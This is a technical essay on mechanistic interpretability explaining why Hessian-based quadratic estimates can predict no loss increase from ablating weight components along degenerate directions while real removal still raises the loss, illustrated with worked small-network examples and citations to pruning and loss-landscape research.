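# Degenerate loss directions: when the Hessian predicts no effect and removing weights still hurts

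## Predicting the cost of removing weights from the Hessian

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what computation a trained network carries out, often want to know how much some part of the weights matters. The direct test is to remove that part and measure how much the outputs change. A large model has too many candidate parts to test them all, so many methods instead use the curvature of a loss function at the trained weights, which takes less computation. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Changing the weights raises the loss a lot in directions where it curves steeply, and appears to have little effect in directions where it hardly curves.

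A degenerate direction is a direction in weight space along which the second derivative of the loss is zero at the trained weights. Removing weights along such a direction can still increase the loss, even though the second derivative predicts no effect, because the second derivative describes the loss only close to the trained weights and removing weights can be a large change.

### Removal as a displacement

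Each setting of the network's N weights, taken across all layers, is a point θ in an N-dimensional space, and the trained network is the point θ*. A component c is one of several vectors in this space that add up to θ*. It may contain a single non-zero weight, all the weights attached to one neuron, or a pattern spread thinly over every layer.

Ablating the component c moves the weights from θ* to θ* − c, so the displacement Δ = −c is as long as the component. In most uses of derivatives in machine learning, we can shrink the step until the local approximation is accurate, but the displacement in an ablation is fixed.

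The cost of the move needs a yardstick. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the behavioural loss for this purpose. With f_θ(x) for the vector of outputs that the weights θ produce on input x, it is

L(θ) = mean over inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

No correct answers appear in it. A training loss compares outputs with labels, so two networks that make different mistakes can score the same, and a network can change its behaviour at no cost. The behavioural loss is zero only if the changed network gives the original outputs on every input in the data. (For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a divergence between output distributions may suit better than a squared difference.)

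L is never negative and equals zero at θ*, so the original weights are a global minimum and the gradient there is zero. This also follows from the formula for the gradient, 2 · mean of J_θ(x)ᵀ(f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)), where J_θ(x) is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per output and one column per weight. At θ*, the difference f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x) is zero for every input. The gradient of L at θ* is therefore zero even if the network is only half-trained, whereas the training loss usually still has a small nonzero gradient when training stops. If an estimate of the behavioural loss is wrong for some ablation, a nonzero gradient at θ* cannot be the reason.

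### The quadratic estimate

The Taylor series of the loss around θ* is

L(θ* + Δ) = L(θ*) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + terms of third and higher order in Δ,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian, both at θ*. The first two terms are zero. The quadratic estimate keeps the next one, ½ΔᵀHΔ, and drops the rest. For an ablation it equals ½cᵀHc, since the minus sign cancels.

For the behavioural loss this estimate has a simple meaning. Differentiating the gradient once more gives two parts, a step that Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, write out in full. One part is 2 · mean of JᵀJ. The other multiplies the second derivatives of the outputs by the difference f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x), and at θ* that difference is zero. So, with J now short for J_θ*(x),

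H = 2 · mean of JᵀJ, and ½ΔᵀHΔ = mean of ‖JΔ‖².

The vector JΔ is the change in the outputs predicted by linear extrapolation from θ*. The quadratic estimate is therefore the exact behavioural loss of the linearised network rather than the original. In the linearised network, every output changes linearly with the weights.

A matrix built as JᵀJ is a Gram matrix: each entry is an inner product, here between the output derivatives for two weights. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues. It has a zero eigenvalue for a direction v only if Jv = 0 on every input, which means that no output on any input responds to a small step along v. These v are the degenerate directions. (Matveev and colleagues put a factor ½ in their loss, which turns H into the plain mean of JᵀJ. Bushnaq and colleagues print that same form although their loss has no ½. The zero eigenvalues are the same either way.)

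Suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the two inputs are always equal (x₁ = x₂ = x), the mean of x² is 1, and training has found θ* = (3, 1). The network then computes 4x. Every entry of H is 2, and its eigenvalues are 4, along (1, 1), and 0, along (1, −1). For the component c = (1, −1), the estimate is zero. Ablating it leaves the weights (2, 2), which still compute 4x, so the estimate is correct. It would be correct for a move of any length along (1, −1), because the loss is exactly flat in that direction. For the first weight alone, c = (3, 0), the estimate is 9. The remaining network computes x, so the real loss is the mean of (3x)², which is also 9.

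The estimate never fails in this example because the output is linear in the weights, so J is the same everywhere. Deep networks multiply the weights of one layer by those of the next, so J changes between θ* and θ* − c.

### Optimal Brain Damage and what came after it

The use of second derivatives to predict the effect of removing weights goes back to *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), in which Le Cun, Denker and Solla set out to shrink a network that read handwritten digits. They defined a weight's saliency as the increase in training error when that weight is deleted. Their network had about 2,600 parameters, and its full Hessian had 6.5 million entries, too many to compute, so they made three approximations. The diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights. The extremal approximation assumes the network is at a minimum of the error, so the gradient term is zero. The quadratic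 approximation drops all terms above second order. Together, these give a saliency of ½hw² for a weight w with second derivative h. Finding h for every weight takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

Le Cun and colleagues found that the sum of the saliencies matched the real error well for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters, after which the real error rose above the prediction. They attributed the gap to the neglected interactions, which add up as more weights are deleted, and to higher-than-quadratic terms, which grow once the deletions reach larger weights. With retraining they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no loss of performance, but retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted ones, so that figure doesn't show that the estimate was accurate.

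In the two-weight network, only the first kind of error occurs. The saliencies are 9 and 1, which sum to 10, but deleting both weights raises the loss by 16. The full quadratic estimate is also 16, so the shortfall comes entirely from ignoring the off-diagonal entries. Both saliencies are nonzero even though the loss is flat along one direction in weight space.

*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) replaced the diagonal approximation with all the second derivatives and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. Interactions between layers matter in language models too. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) multiplied random vectors by the full Hessian of Qwen-0.6B, a small language model, and by a version that kept only the blocks within each layer. The block version's results had a relative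 error of 0.94 and a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the full results. This problem doesn't affect an ablation confined to one layer, because Δ is zero everywhere else and only that layer's block enters ΔᵀHΔ. Predicting the effect of ablating a component that spans layers also requires the blocks between those layers.

The extremal approximation is exact for the behavioural loss, but the quadratic approximation is not, and recent work still uses it. In *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) built a pruning method that computes the second-order term for each weight, including its interactions across layers. They drop the higher-order remainder, "same to prior works". In their experiments they set the perturbation of each weight equal to the weight itself, although the usual justification for dropping the remainder is that the perturbation is small.

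Sun and colleagues also tested how well the resulting scores rank neurons. In ResNet-32, a convolutional image classifier, they masked neurons one at a time, recorded the change in loss, and compared the order with that of the scores. Within layers, the new method's rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.443 on CIFAR-100 and 0.421 on CIFAR-10, two standard image datasets, against 0.287 and 0.347 for Optimal Brain Damage. Across layers, the comparison is less clear. On CIFAR-100, Optimal Brain Damage ranged from 0.222 to 0.541 depending on how the scores were normalised, and the new method ranged from 0.444 to 0.500. So a much more careful second-order term still orders neurons only moderately well. It is hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement is due to the missing higher-order terms, because the neuron scores are sums over many weights and come from a limited number of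 training batches.

When pruning single weights in the same work, Sun and colleagues found that some had a gradient of zero, which made their importance hard to judge. Adding the weight's magnitude to the score solved the problem. In effect, they treated a zero gradient as missing information about the weight, although the score alone would have marked the weight for deletion.

### How many directions have almost no curvature

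Mistakes about degenerate directions matter because they, or ones very close to them, make up most of weight space in trained networks.

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact Hessians for small networks. On a toy task of separating two clouds of points, with networks of 18 to 434 parameters, two eigenvalues were well separated from the rest, which clustered around zero. In larger networks, they clustered more tightly. The pattern held for both squared error and the usual classification loss. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, reports that a large bulk near zero with a few isolated outliers persists across architectures, and attributes it to hidden symmetries near the trained weights.

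A small sample can force some of the Hessian's eigenvalues to be zero. With n inputs and m outputs, the derivatives J for all inputs together have only nm rows, so H has rank at most nm. Matveev and colleagues studied a digit classifier with 152,970 weights on 10,000 images and ten outputs, so at least 52,970 eigenvalues of its behavioural Hessian must be zero, whatever the network has learned. Enough additional images would remove that guarantee. But small samples do not seem to fully explain the bulk, because Arjevani reports that it persists when the samples far outnumber the parameters, and also for the expected loss over the whole data distribution, to which the bound does not apply.

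The evidence for large language models is rougher. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found "a huge rank degeneracy around 0", with about one ten-billionth of the spectral weight elsewhere. That fraction corresponds to about seven directions, but the count is unreliable because the method, ten steps of an iterative eigenvalue algorithm, returns at most ten distinct values and lumps together everything it cannot resolve. The peak was near 10⁻⁶ in one run and near 0.01 in another, and Granziol leaves open whether it is truly at zero.

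All of these spectra except Matveev and colleagues' come from losses that use labels, so they carry over only imperfectly to the behavioural loss. The behavioural Hessian is a Gram matrix and cannot have negative eigenvalues, but the 70-billion-parameter model had eigenvalues as low as about −82,000, and Granziol and Juarev found very large negative ones in a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The Hessian of a training loss is the sum of a Gauss–Newton part, which is built from J, and a part that depends on the remaining errors. Matveev and colleagues show that for squared error on the same data, the Gauss–Newton part equals the behavioural Hessian up to the constant factor. The match is looser for classification losses. Directions with JΔ = 0 still have no Gauss–Newton curvature, but when a model is nearly certain of its answers, directions that change its raw outputs have almost no curvature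 either. Spectra of these losses may therefore overstate how much of weight space is flat for the behavioural loss.

The direct measurements on the behavioural loss come from small networks and support the same conclusion. Matveev and colleagues trained "student" networks of different widths to copy a fixed "teacher" with ten hidden neurons. They then kept only the leading eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian and counted how many a student needed to recover its performance. Each neuron added to a student brought 21 parameters. It raised the number of eigenvectors needed by about 10.8 up to the teacher's width, and by about 1.7 beyond it. Under strict tolerances the count kept growing, which they attribute to many directions with small but non-zero curvature.

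In these experiments, leaving out an eigenvector means subtracting the part of θ* that lies along it, which is an ablation in the sense used above. Matveev and colleagues compared the real behavioural loss with the quadratic estimate for five student widths and one random seed. The estimate was too high when they kept few directions, and too low when they kept many in students wider than the teacher. In the second case, the directions they left out included all those with eigenvalues below a millionth of the largest, which the estimate treated as having no effect on the loss. The comparison does not show whether the underestimate came from tiny curvatures over a long distance or from higher-order terms.

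If we split a network into components and sort them by curvature, we will find many whose removal is predicted to raise the loss by little or nothing. Does that prediction mean they can be removed safely?

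## What governs the loss when the quadratic term vanishes

Removing weights can change the loss even when the quadratic term is zero, because the terms that the quadratic estimate drops can be large over the distance an ablation moves the weights. To find out which of these terms dominates, we expand the outputs first and then the loss.

### The loss along a line

Take a displacement Δ and move along the straight line θ* + tΔ. At t = 0 the network is the original one, and at t = 1 it has lost the whole component. On a given input the outputs depend only on the number t, so they have an ordinary one-variable Taylor series:

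f(θ* + tΔ) − f(θ*) = t·JΔ + (t²/2)·q + (t³/6)·s + …

Here q and s are the second and third derivatives of the outputs with respect to t, at t = 0. Each is a vector with one entry per output and varies from input to input. The vector q describes how the network's response to Δ changes as the weights move along Δ, and it is zero in a linearised network.

The behavioural loss is the mean squared length of this change in the outputs. Squaring the series and averaging over inputs gives

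L(θ* + tΔ) = t²·mean‖JΔ‖² + t³·mean⟨JΔ, q⟩ + t⁴·(¼·mean‖q‖² + ⅓·mean⟨JΔ, s⟩) + …

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product of two vectors. The t⁴ coefficient has two parts because two products contain t⁴: the square of (t²/2)·q, and twice the product of t·JΔ with (t³/6)·s. At t = 1 the first term is the quadratic estimate.

Now suppose Δ is a degenerate direction, so that JΔ = 0 on every input. The cubic term contains JΔ and vanishes too, as does the part of the quartic term that contains s. This leaves

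L(θ* + tΔ) = (t⁴/4)·mean‖q‖² + terms of fifth and higher order.

Removing the component therefore raises the loss by roughly ¼·mean‖q‖², while the Hessian predicts no change. The formula is exact if the outputs are a quadratic function of the weights, as in a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity, because s and all higher derivatives are zero. This is a fourth-order term of the loss, but it is practical to compute because it needs only second derivatives of the outputs.

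If q is also zero on every input, the leading term of the loss is (t⁶/36)·mean‖s‖², where s is the third derivative of the outputs along Δ. In general, if the k-th derivative is the first that is nonzero on at least one input, the leading term is proportional to t²ᵏ.

The leading power is even at any minimum of any loss. Close to the minimum, the first non-zero term of the series dominates. If its power were odd, it would change sign with t, and the loss would fall below the minimum on one side. Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, state the third-order case, that at every minimum the third derivative must be zero along any direction where the second derivative is zero. They illustrate a violation with the function y³ − 3x²y. Its gradient and second derivatives are all zero at the origin, but along the y-axis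 it equals y³, which is negative for negative y. Training can stall at such a point of the training loss, but θ* cannot be such a point of the behavioural loss, because it is a global minimum of that loss by construction.

### The crossover distance

Where the curvature is small but not zero, the quadratic term governs short moves and the quartic term governs longer ones. Write ‖JΔ‖ and ‖q‖ for the root-mean-square lengths of these vectors over the inputs. Ignoring the terms that mix JΔ with q or s, the quadratic and quartic terms are equal when t²‖JΔ‖² = (t⁴/4)‖q‖², which gives the crossover distance

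t_c = 2‖JΔ‖/‖q‖.

The distance t_c is measured as a fraction of the component, so if t_c = 0.05, the quartic term overtakes the quadratic one after we have removed a twentieth of the component. The quadratic estimate holds for the whole ablation (t = 1) only if t_c is well above 1, which means ‖q‖ is well below 2‖JΔ‖.

How far t_c must exceed 1 depends on the cubic term. As long as s and later derivatives are negligible, the change in the outputs is t·JΔ + (t²/2)·q. By the triangle inequality, the ratio of the real loss to the quadratic estimate then lies between (1 − t/t_c)² and (1 + t/t_c)², for t up to t_c. To guarantee an error below 10% at t = 1, t_c must be at least about 20. If q is unrelated to JΔ, the cubic term averages out, the ratio is 1 + (t/t_c)², and a t_c of about 3.2 is enough. When q points against JΔ, the second-order change in the outputs partly cancels the first-order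 change, and the quadratic estimate is too high.

JΔ grows in proportion to the component's length and q grows with its square, so doubling the length halves t_c. Measuring the crossover as a fraction of the component also avoids a problem with measuring it in weight space. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant without changing the network's function. Matveev and colleagues point out that this rescaling changes the Hessian's eigenvalues. If we rescale the component along with the weights, the outputs along the line stay the same for every t, and so does t_c.

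When q is zero along the whole path, there is no crossover and the second-order estimate is exact. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) uses such a case to score neurons for pruning. If the outputs depend linearly on a neuron's activation and that activation is replaced by its mean, the mean squared change in the outputs is exactly the activation's variance times the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. For neurons further from the output, the score is a second-order approximation, and Asiaee calls its assumptions local.

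### An example with one weight

Bushnaq and colleagues give a loss with a single weight that shows the crossover clearly:

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, with c much smaller than 1.

The trained weight is at w = 0, so w is the distance moved. A model with two outputs, cw and w², has exactly this loss. For a displacement of length 1, its JΔ is (c, 0) and its q is (0, 2), and the formula above gives t_c = 2c/2 = c. Bushnaq and colleagues use the example to show how the volume of low-loss weights depends on the loss scale, but it applies equally to the size of an ablation. The Hessian is 2c², so the quadratic estimate is c²w², and the real loss is larger by a factor of 1 + w²/c². For c = 0.1:

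| Distance moved, w | Quadratic estimate | Real loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.00000101 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 |

At w = 1 the estimate is too low by a factor of 101. With c = 0.01 the factor is about 10,000, so the estimate gets worse as the direction gets flatter, even though the real loss at w = 1 barely changes.

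The quadratic and quartic terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴ and the loss is 2c⁴. Bushnaq and colleagues give the loss at which the behaviour changes as c^(1/4), which appears to be a mistake. For c = 0.1, their formula gives 0.56 instead of the correct 0.0002, and at a loss of 0.56 the quartic term already supplies about 99% of the total.

An error this large changes the order in which a method would remove components. Suppose a second component has an ordinary quadratic loss, and removing it raises the loss by 0.05. A method that ranks components by the quadratic estimate would remove the component with c = 0.1 first, because its predicted increase is only 0.01, although its actual increase is 1.01.

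Even direct tests can miss the increase in loss if we cut the component into smaller pieces. If we divide the move to w = 1 into ten pieces of length 0.1, removing any one of them raises the loss by 0.0002. These ten increases add up to 0.002, but removing all ten pieces together raises the loss by 1.01, about 500 times as much.

### A bound on the error

We can bound the error from the terms that the estimate drops using a lemma from Anandkumar and Ge. It covers functions whose third derivatives at any two points x and y differ by at most M·‖x − y‖, for some constant M. Such a function differs from its third-order Taylor polynomial by at most (M/24)‖Δ‖⁴. (The lemma is printed with the wrong sign on the quadratic term.) In a degenerate direction of the behavioural loss that polynomial is zero, so removing the component increases the loss by at most (M/24)‖Δ‖⁴. In the one-weight example the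 third derivative is 24w, so M = 24 and the bound is w⁴, which exactly equals the dropped term.

The bound assumes that the third derivative exists and that a single M bounds its size along the whole segment from θ* to θ* − c. ReLU networks violate the first assumption because their outputs have kinks where neurons switch on or off, and derivatives at θ* contain no information about the far side of a kink. For large smooth networks, M is hard to obtain because it depends on points far from θ*. A small bound would show that a removal is safe, but a large one doesn't show that it is harmful.

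### Language models and the KL divergence

For a language model, the natural behavioural loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the changed network's probabilities for the next token are from the original ones. Let p be the original probabilities on one input and δ the change in the logits, the raw scores that the network converts to probabilities. Then

KL = log(Σᵢ pᵢ·exp(δᵢ)) − Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ.

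To second order in δ this equals ½·δᵀCδ, with C = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is half the variance of δ under the probabilities p. Putting in the series for the outputs, the quadratic term is (t²/2)·mean[(JΔ)ᵀC(JΔ)]. It vanishes only if JΔ raises all the logits on an input by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The leading term is then

(t⁴/8)·mean[qᵀCq].

The crossover distance keeps its form, with C weighting the lengths of JΔ and q.

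The quadratic estimate is exact for squared error whenever the outputs are linear in the weights, but it can fail even then for the KL divergence, which is not a quadratic function of the logits. Suppose the original network gives some token a probability of one in a million, and an ablation raises that token's logit by 20 and changes nothing else. The quadratic estimate is about 0.0002, but the real divergence is about 6.2. The curvature is small because the original network gives the token almost no probability, even though the ablated network gives it nearly all.

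In *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, Tang, Chen and Liu (2026) studied this effect for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models, which contains the same matrix C. They prove that the Hessian of this loss shrinks towards zero as a network becomes certain of the correct answers, provided the derivatives of the logits stay bounded. They also measured the loss along the direction of the optimiser's update in six small models, including a character-level language model, two image classifiers and one-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The loss was roughly quadratic near its minimum along that direction. Further out it rose much faster, like the distance raised to a power between 6.5 and 10.9 depending on the model, and then grew more slowly. At a power of 10.9, doubling the distance multiplies the loss by about 1,900, compared with 4 for a quadratic and 16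 for a quartic.

In the modular division model, the quadratic region ended at about the length of a single optimiser step, and an ablation usually moves the weights much further than that. But Tang and colleagues chose checkpoints just before sudden spikes in the training loss, where the loss is likely to be unusually steep. They also measured a loss computed from labels, along directions picked by the optimiser. Their results show that the loss can grow much faster than quartically over short distances, but not how often this happens in ablations.

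*Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) cites earlier work by Jules and colleagues that found the quadratic approximation fundamentally inadequate for cross-entropy near a minimum. The paper itself studies the squared-error loss for factoring a non-zero matrix into a product of several others. The Hessian at a minimum of this loss is never the zero matrix, but the loss can still have zero curvature in many directions.

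### How far the estimate reaches in trained networks

The quadratic approximation can work well over the distances that training covers. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters and saved it after every 10% of training. From each saved point, they continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, built from the Gauss–Newton part of the curvature, and compared the true loss of the resulting weights with that of the normal run. When they started in the first half of training, the quadratic run's decrease in true loss stayed within 10% of the normal run's for at most 1.9% of the training budget. When they started at the 90% mark, it stayed within 10% for 8.4% to 10% of the budget, where 10% was the longest window they tested.

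In the same study, an approximation that linearises the network but keeps the cross-entropy loss usually held for longer than the full quadratic. From the 70% mark, it lasted for 3.5% to 7.7% of the budget, depending on the batch size, against 1.0% to 4.8% for the full quadratic. So part of the quadratic model's error came from the shape of the loss function and not from the network, as in the example with the unlikely token.

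These results support the quadratic estimate for small changes to a model near the end of training. In an ablation, the component being removed determines the size and direction of the change, so the change may not be small. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) tested the second-order estimate on networks that learn several tasks in turn, and found it more accurate at low learning rates, which keep the change in the weights small. The estimate held fairly far from the trained weights but broke down beyond a certain distance. That distance was similar across tasks and random seeds, and it grew in proportion to the size of the network.

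### Growth slower than quadratic

In other directions the quadratic estimate is too high. For *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) trained three image classifiers (VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet121) by gradient descent until the loss stopped falling, then plotted the loss along the gradient direction. In all three, the curvature was highest at the bottom and fell with distance, so the loss grew more slowly than a quadratic. They note that the Taylor expansion is valid only within a very small radius.

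Another model with one weight shows how this effect arises. For an input x, the output is |xw| up to a maximum of 1. The trained weight is w = 0, which gives an output of zero on every input. All the labels are also zero, so the training loss and the behavioural loss are the same. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and C, the loss is (C²/3)w² up to |w| = 1/C, and 1 − 2/(3C|w|) for larger |w|. With C = 10, the quadratic estimate at w = 1 is about 33, but the real loss is 0.93. Large inputs produce the steep curvature near zero, but their outputs are also the first to reach the limit of 1 as |w| grows.

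*Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2023) derives slower-than-quadratic growth of the loss in a simple two-layer model. The derivation follows weights at which gradient descent is on the edge of instability. These weights need not lie on a straight line, so the result is only loosely relevant to ablation.

The quartic term, ¼·mean‖q‖², also comes from derivatives at θ*, so it can be far too high if the outputs stop responding before t = 1. It is good evidence that a predicted loss increase of zero is wrong, but only a rough guide to the actual increase.

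Saturating outputs and quartic terms could together explain why Matveev and colleagues found both positive and negative errors in their student networks, although they did not test either explanation.

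## Network structures that give a zero second derivative and a costly removal

A small step along a degenerate direction can leave the outputs unchanged for several reasons, and the reason determines what happens when a weight is removed, which is a larger step. The changes in two weights may cancel, a second path may already do the same job, a neuron may be far from its threshold, or a weight may multiply a signal that is always zero. Of these cases, only the last guarantees that removal has no effect. Examples with two or three weights are small enough to work out exactly.

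### Weights that multiply

A signal passes through one layer's weights and then the next layer's, so the outputs depend on products of weights. The smallest network of this kind is f = abx. Let the mean of x² be 1 and the trained weights be a = 2 and b = 0.5, so the network outputs x. The behavioural loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero along the curved valley ab = 1 in the plane of the two weights.

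At the trained weights, J = (b, a)x = (0.5x, 2x). A step along (2, −0.5) gives JΔ = 0, so this is the degenerate direction and the tangent to the valley. The trained weights have a large component along it, c = (1.765, −0.441). Removing c leaves the weights (0.235, 0.941), whose product is 0.221. The output falls to 22% of its original size and the loss is 0.606, although the Hessian predicts 0. Removing only a fraction t of c gives a product of 1 − 0.779t² and a loss of exactly 0.606t⁴.

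The cost depends on how unequal the two weights are. For a = r and b = 1/r, removing the component along the tangent keeps a fraction 4/(r² + r⁻²)² of the output:

| r | Weights (a, b) | Output kept | Real loss | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 100% | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 0.67) | 55% | 0.20 | 5.4 |
| 2 | (2, 0.5) | 22% | 0.61 | 8.5 |
| 3 | (3, 0.33) | 5% | 0.91 | 18.2 |

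The quadratic estimate is zero in every row. It is correct at r = 1 only because the weights (1, 1) are perpendicular to the tangent (1, −1). The valley still bends there. A method that splits the weights differently could produce the component (0.5, −0.5), and removing it would leave weights of (0.5, 1.5) and a loss of 0.06.

A ReLU neuron behaves the same way because its contribution to the next layer scales with the length of its incoming weight vector (bias included) times the length of its outgoing one. Matveev and colleagues confirm that the directions that rescale a ReLU neuron have zero curvature in the behavioural Hessian. In a network with one hidden layer and no output bias, different neurons' rescaling directions share no weights. If every neuron's incoming vector is four times as long as its outgoing one, removing the weights' components along all of these directions reduces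 the network's output to 22% of its original value, although the predicted increase in loss is zero.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, works against this imbalance. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, point out that the gradient of the outputs is always at right angles to a symmetry direction, a direction in which the weights can change continuously without changing the network's function. The training loss therefore never pushes the weights along the valley, and under gradient descent with very small steps, a² − b² keeps its initial value. A penalty μ‖θ‖² does push the weights along the valley, towards its point of smallest norm, a = b = 1. The difference then shrinks by a factor of exp(−4μT), where T is the sum of the step sizes. At an exact minimum of the penalised loss, the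 weights have no component along any exact symmetry direction, so there is nothing to remove in those directions.

Training may stop long before that point. Kühn and Rosenow trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with μ = 0.0001, a momentum of 0.9 and a step size that started at 0.005 and fell by a fifth each epoch. If momentum counts as a tenfold increase in step size, T is about 390, and the difference would shrink by only about 14%. This rough estimate ignores gradient noise. Matveev and colleagues trained their networks without weight decay.

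The step size also limits how unequal the weights can be, because gradient descent becomes unstable where the largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2 divided by the step size. At a step size of 0.1, the eigenvalue limit is 20, which still allows weights slightly more unequal than those in the last row of the table.

For whole matrices the result depends on the symmetry. Suppose a linear network computes W₂W₁x. For any square matrix A of the right size, changing W₁ by −AW₁ and W₂ by +W₂A is a degenerate direction. After a fraction t of this move the network computes W₂(I − t²A²)W₁x, so the loss is exactly

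t⁴ · mean‖W₂A²W₁x‖².

If A has a single 1 on its diagonal, A² = A, and the full move deletes all signal through that hidden unit. If A generates a rotation between two hidden units, A² = −I on that pair, and the full move doubles the signal through them. If A has a single entry off the diagonal, A² = 0, and the loss stays constant at any distance along the straight line. These directions all have a Hessian eigenvalue of zero and the same origin, but removing them changes the loss by different amounts.

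Transformers contain many such products. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, reads with a matrix W_V and writes with a matrix W_O, and these matrices affect the output only through their product W_O·W_V. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count d² free directions per head, where d is the head's internal dimension. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 heads with d = 64, for a total of 589,824 such directions, about half a percent of its 124 million weights.

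### Channels to infinity

Training can also drive the weights towards extreme imbalance. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained small fully connected networks on regression tasks from ordinary random starting weights. In many runs, the loss kept falling extremely slowly while the input weights of two neurons became equal and their output weights grew without limit in opposite directions. Without close inspection, these runs appear to have reached a flat minimum with finite weights.

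To see why the loss hardly changes, let the two neurons have input weights w + gu and w − gu, where u is a unit vector and g is half the distance between them, and let their output weights be k and −k. For small g, their combined output is

k·σ((w + gu)·x) − k·σ((w − gu)·x) ≈ 2kg · (u·x) · σ′(w·x),

where σ is the activation function and σ′ its derivative. This is a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate, a unit that a single ordinary neuron cannot compute. Its size depends only on the product kg. As g shrinks and k grows, the network moves along the same kind of valley as ab = 1, with an imbalance k/g that has no limit.

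The table above therefore extends to this case. With g = 0.1 and k = 5, the ratio k/g is 50, and removing the weights' component along the channel leaves about 0.2% of the gated unit's output. The outputs change along the channel only in proportion to g², so the quadratic estimate shrinks as g⁴ and is close to zero. The effect of removal is a prediction from Martinelli and colleagues' formula, since they did not test removals. They did measure the channel's geometry, and found that its slope falls in proportion to g³ while the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows like 1/g². As g shrinks, the channel therefore becomes extremely flat in one direction and steeper in others.

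In their runs, 1/g never exceeded a few hundred. With a finite step size, training stops where the largest eigenvalue reaches the stability limit, and regularisation also stops it partway. They found channels in every dataset they tried, more often when the target function was rougher, and in every hidden layer of deeper networks. They expect large models to have channels too, but have not yet counted them there.

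### Redundant paths

Suppose two layers correct the same error one after the other. The earlier layer removes a share a of the error, and the later one removes a share b of what is left, so the output is

f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

At a = b = 1 either layer is enough. The output's derivatives with respect to a and b are 1 − b and 1 − a, which are both zero, so the whole Hessian of the loss is zero. Removing either weight leaves the loss unchanged, in agreement with the quadratic estimate. Removing both changes the output from 1 to 0 and raises the loss by 1. Removing a fraction t of both at once gives a loss of t⁴.

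Ablating one weight at a time reveals the imbalance in abx but not this redundancy, because here removing either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged. With three layers in sequence, f = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃), removing any two of the weights has no effect, but removing all three raises the loss by 1. As all three shrink to zero together, the loss is t⁶, which is only 0.016 at the halfway point. The quartic term is zero, so a fourth-order check would also miss the increase.

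The loss is zero wherever a = 1 or b = 1, and these two lines cross at (1, 1). Bushnaq and colleagues note that at such a crossing, the rank of the Hessian no longer measures how freely the weights can move. Training is unlikely to reach (1, 1) exactly, but the estimate also fails nearby. At a = 1 and b = 0.9, the estimate for removing both weights is 0.01, but the real loss is 1. At a = 1 and b = 0.6, the estimate is 0.16, still about six times too low.

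Weight decay again reduces the problem. The points of the cross with the smallest norm are (1, 0) and (0, 1). At those points, the quadratic estimate of the loss increase from removing the nonzero weight is 1, which is correct.

If two neurons are duplicates, with identical input weights, the network depends only on the sum of their output weights, so shifting any amount of output weight from one to the other leaves the loss unchanged. Removing one of the neurons changes the sum, so it is not a step in that flat direction, and its cost already appears in the Hessian. Martinelli and colleagues found duplicates in 10% to 30% of their smallest networks, which had no biases and a single output. Duplicates almost disappeared when the networks had biases.

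### Thresholds and saturation

A neuron that is switched off by a wide margin does not respond to small changes in its input. Take

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − ax − bx)

at x = 1 with a = b = 1.5. The ReLU receives −2 and outputs 0, so f = 1. Any small change in a or b leaves the ReLU off, so the derivatives of every order are zero. Removing one weight raises the ReLU's input to −0.5, which still leaves it off. Removing both raises the input to 1, the output falls to 0 and the loss is 1. If we remove a fraction t of both, the loss stays at zero until t = 2/3 and is (3t − 2)² after that.

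More terms of the Taylor series therefore cannot predict this increase in loss, and the only way to find it from the loss function itself is to evaluate that function beyond the threshold.

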